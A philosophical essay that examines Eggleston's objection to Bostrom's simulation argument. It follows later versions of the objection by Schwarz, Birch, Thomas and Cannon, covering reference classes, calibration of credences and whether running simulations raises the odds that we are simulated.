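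Bostrom made the same argument in his 2011 emails, which Eric Schwitzgebel (2011) published on his blog. Schwitzgebel objected that Napoleon need not doubt that he is Napoleon, however many deluded people believe that they are, because his grounds for the belief are different from theirs. Bostrom asked whether the alternative was to be certain of being simulated when everybody is, but certain of *not* being simulated as soon as one person like us isn't. He also imagined someone whom others move in and out of a simulation on alternate days without their noticing. If that person were always certain of not being simulated and bet accordingly, they would soon lose a lot of money.

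The continuity argument is less effective against Eggleston. Suppose we are the original civilization and run n simulations, each as populous as our own history. The simulated fraction is then n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it, because we are not simulated. Everyone like us could be simulated only if somebody else were simulating *us*, and running more simulations ourselves would not make that happen. Eggleston can therefore agree that we would be certain we were simulated if everyone like us were, without becoming more confident as n grows. Bostrom would have to argue instead that people in a simulated copy could reason the same way and would be wrong.

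### Simulators unlike us

Bostrom and Eggleston must also each choose a reference class, the group in which you treat yourself as equally likely to be any member. Bostrom's formula counts only people who live before the posthuman stage, and Schwitzgebel assumes that this is because we know we are not posthuman. Eggleston also excludes people on the basis of something we know, but he excludes only simulated people, whereas Bostrom excludes posthumans whether or not they are simulated.

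The choice also affects P(W), since P(W) depends on which outside civilizations count. In his FAQ, Bostrom considers the possibility that aliens are simulating us. He replies that his hypothesis formally includes this, but that mentioning aliens is redundant because whoever built the computer is our "home" civilization by definition. On that definition, if we are simulated, our home civilization did create us. Eggleston's rule makes sense only if "our own civilization" means the people who share our world, not whoever is simulating it.

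Bostrom concentrates on ancestor-simulations because he thinks the method is more secure there. The simulators' ancestors resemble the people they simulate, so it is fairly natural to be indifferent between the two groups. He is less sure that an indifference principle holds among very different observers. If we count only people like us, we can leave out the aliens' ancestors, but then we have to guess how many of the aliens' simulations contain humans. Bostrom sees little basis for that guess except speculation about their motives.

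P(W) is lower if W requires an outside civilization with a past like ours than if W allows any species with a large enough computer. Including every kind of simulator therefore raises P(W), but Bostrom's figure for the number of *ancestor*-simulations can then no longer be used to work out how many people like us those simulators would create.

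## Later versions of the objection

Most later writers who make Eggleston's point seem to have found it independently. The philosophers Wolfgang Schwarz and Teruji Thomas each come close to it without citing the review, and only Cannon names Eggleston. Readers of Bostrom's paper also come up with the objection themselves in online discussions. In one, a participant who expects the argument to survive agrees that the objection is valid against the paper as written, because the indifference principle alone doesn't yield the conclusion. The participant also finds the FAQ's answer insufficient and is unsure whether a small change to the principle would repair the argument.

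### Knowing that we are not in the future

Schwarz (2026) puts the objection in terms of time in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, a blog post with the same title as Bostrom's published paper. He considers a simplified version of the argument: we will probably create many simulated people with experiences just like ours, and we are equally likely to be any of the people with those experiences, so we are probably simulated. The evidence for the first step concerns simulated people who don't exist yet, and Schwarz replies, "But I know that I'm not in the future!"

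Suppose that everything we know about physics and technology makes it very likely that simulated people will exist one day, and very unlikely that any exist now. Then the evidence for the argument's first step is also evidence against its conclusion, so there must be a mistake in the reasoning between them.

The point about time does not settle the matter, because people simulated in the year 3000 can also say that they are not in the future, just as all four civilizations could make the same true remark. But Schwarz has a more general complaint that the argument undermines itself, because if we are simulated, we can no longer trust the evidence about computers that led us to think so.

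Schwarz compares this with an argument about Boltzmann brains, brains that form by chance out of randomly moving matter, with false memories. Physics may imply that such brains vastly outnumber ordinary ones with the same experiences. By indifference, each of us is then probably a Boltzmann brain. But physics, as we ordinarily understand it, also includes the fact that we live on a planet about 150 million kilometres from a star, and no Boltzmann brain does. Schwarz infers that we must either give up indifference or assign a low probability to what we think we know about physics. Strictly, that probability would have to be zero, since being a Boltzmann brain is incompatible with that knowledge. He gives up indifference.

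Schwarz instead assigns a negligible probability, before any evidence, to scenarios in which our ordinary methods of finding things out would mislead us. He puts simulations in the same category as the possibility that the world will turn into plum jam tomorrow, which nobody should take seriously even though nothing we have observed rules it out. Chalmers holds that trees in a simulation are real trees, so simulated people are mostly right about their surroundings. Schwarz is not convinced, but says that even if Chalmers is right, a simulation would add a layer of reality we don't need. He admits that this begs the question against anyone who thinks we are simulated, but he does not consider that a problem.

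This gives Eggleston a reason, missing from the review, to think that nobody is simulating us. It is not quite a reason for a small P(W), since a civilization in a distant galaxy would be an outside world without being an extra layer of reality. The reason also has to be very strong. If we learned that there were a million simulated histories like ours for every original one, Schwarz could keep the probability of being simulated below 10% only by treating any given simulated life as less than one nine-millionth as likely to be his as any given unsimulated one.

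He also argues that our experiences are richer and more coherent than most programs would generate. That may count against simulations in general, but not against ancestor-simulations, whose inhabitants have coherent experiences by definition.

Schwarz concedes that if Chalmers is right about trees, simulated people can trust their discoveries about what exists, including how powerful computers can be. They go wrong only about what doesn't exist, such as when they conclude that nothing exists beyond their own world. A very low P(W) is a conclusion of that kind, so anyone who relies on it has to trust our methods on the very question where they would fail if we were simulated.

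### Which of our beliefs to keep

The philosopher Jonathan Birch had already accused Bostrom of selective scepticism in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* (2013). He objects that the argument takes us to have good evidence about the physical limits of computing, but not about our own physical constitution. He considers two ways of removing this imbalance and argues that neither preserves Bostrom's conclusion. He allows that selective scepticism might be reasonable in unusual circumstances, but says we are not in them.

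For example, a woman in Lisbon drinking from a mug with a chipped handle might write down the history of the universe as she believes it to be, including herself, the mug, and the million ancestor-simulations her descendants will run. No record of the mug will survive, so nobody in those simulations will drink from one exactly like it. She can therefore easily find herself in this history, because the only person in it with that mug lives in the original world.

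Eggleston excludes simulated people because we create them. The woman can exclude all the simulated people in her history without asking who created them, because none of them sees what she sees. So an argument can't start from her ordinary picture of the world and show that she doesn't know where she is in it.

Yet a chipped mug is a ridiculous reason to think one isn't simulated. Suppose she learns that a photograph of her kitchen will survive after all, and that the simulators will copy the mug exactly. It would be strange if she went from being certain that she lives in the original world to being nearly certain that she doesn't. Bostrom meant his example of the gene sequence to cover such differences.

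### A version that starts before the evidence

Some philosophers try to save the argument by asking what it would have been reasonable to believe before making any observations. Suppose we know only that the world contains one original history and nine simulated ones, and that in one of the ten a woman drinks from a certain chipped mug. Nothing about the mug suggests which history it belongs to, so each has a probability of one tenth. When the woman later sees the mug in her hand, these probabilities don't change, because she would see it whichever history it belonged to. If she is sure that the world has this structure, she should be 90% confident that she is simulated.

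Even if she isn't sure of it, she must give nine times as much credence to living in one of nine simulations as to living in the original history with nine simulations to come. She can therefore give the second possibility at most 10%, since giving it 70%, for example, would require a credence of 630% in the first.

This answers Eggleston more directly than anything in Bostrom's replies. Eggleston treats P(W), the probability that an outside world exists, as independent of what we expect our descendants to do, so he can make P(W) as small as he likes while still thinking it likely that they will run simulations. Here the two probabilities are linked. Someone who thinks there is a 4% chance that we are the original civilization and will run nine simulations must assign a probability of at least 36% to our being in one of nine simulations, and so at least the same to the existence of an outside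 world.

Eggleston could say that a world like ours is more likely to be an original than a simulated one, but he would have to favor the original strongly enough to offset the number of simulations. If there are a million simulations, and he thinks we are a thousand times as likely to be in the original as in any particular one of them, the odds are still a thousand to one that we are simulated.

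The woman can also respond by becoming nearly certain that her descendants will never run ancestor-simulations, which lets her go on believing that she lives in the original world. Because the argument doesn't settle which belief she should give up, it supports Bostrom's conclusion that at least one of his three alternatives is true, but not the claim that we are simulated.

This version of the objection needs a stronger assumption than Bostrom's. His bland principle concerns only which observer you are in a given world, while this version compares different possible worlds and treats those with the same structure as about equally likely. What counts as the same structure is a matter of judgement. Suppose our descendants will simulate only intelligent birds. We are not birds, but the situation could also be described as one species simulating another and misleading the simulated species about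 which species it will later simulate. Under that description, we could be the simulated species. It is much less clear that worlds matching such an abstract description should be assigned equal probabilities, and choosing how to describe the worlds is the sort of choice that leads to Bertrand's paradox.

Counting each simulated person as a separate chance of being us could also prove too much. Suppose all our evidence suggested that simulating people was impossible. We could still imagine an enormous outside world that runs a trillion trillion simulations of people with exactly that evidence, and their number could outweigh almost any evidence that we are not simulated. We can avoid this problem by comparing only worlds with equal populations, or by giving enormous worlds a much lower probability from the start, but the second remedy needs its own justification.

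### Thomas's argument from expected numbers

Thomas goes further than Bostrom, arguing that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. In the version of *Simulation Expectation* published in 2024, he begins with a difficulty close to Eggleston's. Suppose we find that our civilization creates far more simulated people than it has members. If we are in the original world, it follows straightforwardly that most people are simulated. If we aren't, we learn little about how many unsimulated people there are or how many simulations they run.

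His solution is to build the assumption of being unsimulated into the argument. He has three premises, all of which refer to a class of people living on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth:

- High Expectation: if I am not simulated, the *expected* number of simulated people for each unsimulated one in the class is high.
- Calibration: if I knew only that I was in the class and that it contained r simulated people for each unsimulated one, the odds that I was simulated would be r to 1.
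- Admissibility: the rest of my evidence makes little or no difference, either to the odds that I am simulated or to the expected ratio if I am not.

These premises imply that the odds of my being simulated are at least about as high as the expected ratio. In Thomas's example, if I am not simulated, there is a 90% chance that the class contains no simulated people (A) and a 10% chance that it contains 100 for each unsimulated person (B). The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.

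I can now compare three cases. I give a weight of 1 to the case in which B is true and I am not simulated. The case in which A is true and I am not simulated is nine times as likely, so it gets 9. By Calibration, the case in which B is true and I *am* simulated gets 100. The odds that I am simulated are then 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, even though I began by thinking that simulations would probably never happen.

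The result depends on taking 10% as the probability of B given that we are not simulated. The overall probability of B is then 101/110, or about 92%. Someone who instead starts with an overall probability of 10% for B gets only about a 9.9% probability of being simulated, and has to think that the chance of B is about one in 900 if we are not simulated. Thomas needs the ordinary forecast to hold given that we are not simulated, but anyone who accepts Calibration has a reason to revise it.

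Eggleston would have to revise it too. Suppose he puts P(W) at 1%, so that he is at most 1% confident of being simulated. By Calibration, the probability that he lives in the original world and B is true is then at most 0.01%. He therefore can't also expect his descendants to run 100 simulations. To keep both beliefs, he has to reject Calibration or claim evidence that distinguishes him from the simulated people in the class.

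Thomas acknowledges that such evidence is a problem for Admissibility. We would ordinarily say we know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless, but simulators would probably save effort by only making it look that way. If the class includes only people in universes that really are vast and mostly lifeless, few simulated people belong to it and the expected ratio falls. If the class is wider, we have further evidence that we are not simulated. One possible solution is to say that our evidence consists only of how things appear. Thomas prefers to allow evidence about the world itself, and tentatively suggests that if appearances strongly support our being simulated, we may not know that the universe is as it looks.

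### Whether running simulations raises the odds

Bostrom and the philosopher Preston Greene both claim that finding a secret laboratory full of simulated worlds, or being about to run such simulations ourselves, should make us confident that we are simulated. Thomas replies that it need not, because new evidence raises the odds of being simulated only if we are more likely to come across it in a simulation than in the original world. He also repeats Lyle Crawford's 2013 version of Eggleston's exclusion, that discovering many simulations would hardly make it likely that we live in one of *those*.

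Thomas, developing an argument by Peter Lewis, gives an example with the same structure as that of the 13 civilizations but with larger numbers. An original world runs 100 simulations, and each of these runs another 100, which run none. About 99% of the worlds contain no simulations. Finding simulations in our world would therefore be evidence that it is the original.

How confident we should be that we are simulated after this discovery depends on the starting odds. The illustration has 10,100 simulated worlds and one original, so if we treat them all as equally likely to be ours, the odds of being simulated start at 10,100 to 1. Of the 101 worlds that contain simulations, 100 are themselves simulated. Discovering that our world contains simulations therefore cuts the odds to 100 to 1, which counts against our being simulated but still leaves us about 99% confident that we are.

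But we might learn only that there *appear* to be simulations in the laboratory, since we can't see what is happening inside the computers. Thomas sees no reason why simulated people should be much more likely than others to find apparent simulations. He also doesn't think we can apply his own argument again with a higher expected ratio, because we would first have to narrow the class to people who seem to have found simulations, and the expected ratio in that class might be no higher than before.

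Eggleston is therefore right that we can't infer the chance that we are simulated from the number of simulations we run. But Thomas still treats our forecasts as relevant. On the assumption that we are an original civilization, he uses what we might do as evidence of what such a civilization might do.

### Cannon's fourth alternative

Cannon, who published his derivation in December 2025 and updated it in September 2026, is the only one of these writers to start from Eggleston. He adds a factor, P(OTHERS), to Bostrom's formula. The fraction of people who live in computed worlds becomes

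P(OTHERS) · P(SUPERS | OTHERS) · P(CHOOSE) · N / (P(OTHERS) · P(SUPERS | OTHERS) · P(CHOOSE) · N + 1)

P(OTHERS) is the fraction of all worlds that become human before ours, and P(SUPERS | OTHERS) is the fraction of human worlds that become posthuman before ours. P(CHOOSE) is the fraction of posthuman worlds that choose to compute human ones, and N is the average number of human worlds that each of these computes. If N is enormous, either one of the other factors is close to zero or the whole fraction is close to one. Cannon translates this into four alternatives about our own world and concludes that we should be nearly certain of at least one. Three are versions of Bostrom's, and the fourth is that ours is the first or only human world.

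The translation goes wrong at the new alternative. Cannon says that if a fraction w of worlds became human before ours, our credence that ours is the first or only one should be 1 − w. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds and ours is the eleventh to become human. Then w is 1%, and by this rule we should be 99% confident that ours is the first or only one, although ten came before it. The rule makes better sense if w is the *probability* that any earlier human world exists, which is how Cannon explains it in the calculator accompanying the derivation. In that case, w is close to Eggleston's P(W).

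Cannon also makes our own future relevant again by assuming that our chance of becoming posthuman matches the rate at which earlier worlds did. Eggleston can suppose that all the others died out and that we will survive, but Cannon would take their failure as a sign that we will fail too.

The word "before" makes Cannon's exclusion stricter. It doesn't rule out anyone who could be simulating us, since they must have existed before the simulation began, but it does rule out later civilizations. Suppose we live in an original world, and a civilization in a distant galaxy will arise a million years from now and simulate many people like us. Eggleston would count this as a world other than ours that could come to run ancestor-simulations, which makes W true, but Cannon would not, because it comes after us. Yet the people in those simulations will also see no earlier civilization in their sky,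 so we can leave the later civilization out only if we already know that we are not among them. Eggleston's wording avoids this mistake, though his own exclusion has a similar weakness.

Cannon adds the fourth alternative, then removes it with a principle of technological uniformity, under which feasible technologies tend to emerge repeatedly among civilizations with similar physics. He reasons that if we can compute worlds, our predecessors probably could too. He then takes P(OTHERS) to be close to 1, and the calculator sets it to exactly 1 when the user chooses this version.

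The appeal to uniform physics begs the question. Eggleston asks how likely it is that another civilization exists, and from uniform physics we can infer only what such a civilization could do if it existed. Suppose each of n suitable places outside our world has an independent probability p of producing a human-like civilization. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Uniform physics may justify using the same p everywhere, but we can't infer the size of p or n from it. If p were one in 10³⁰ and n were 10²², the chance would be about one in a hundred million, even with the same physics everywhere.

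Cannon also appeals to mediocrity, the idea that we should assume we are typical. But if ours is the only human world, it is also the typical one, so mediocrity doesn't imply that there are others. An infinite universe would supply that premise and could raise P(W) to nearly 1, but this argument relies on the size of the universe and needs no principle about technology.

Even granting all this, Cannon's result holds only if physics is uniform. Besnard's doubt applies here too, so we would need a separate reason to think that any simulators' physics is like ours. Someone only half sure of uniformity can't simply adopt the formula's credence of close to 1. Cannon's most general version counts worlds made by other means, such as terraforming planets or creating new universes, along with computed ones. This makes N larger, but the argument still has to assume that an earlier civilization existed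 to create them.
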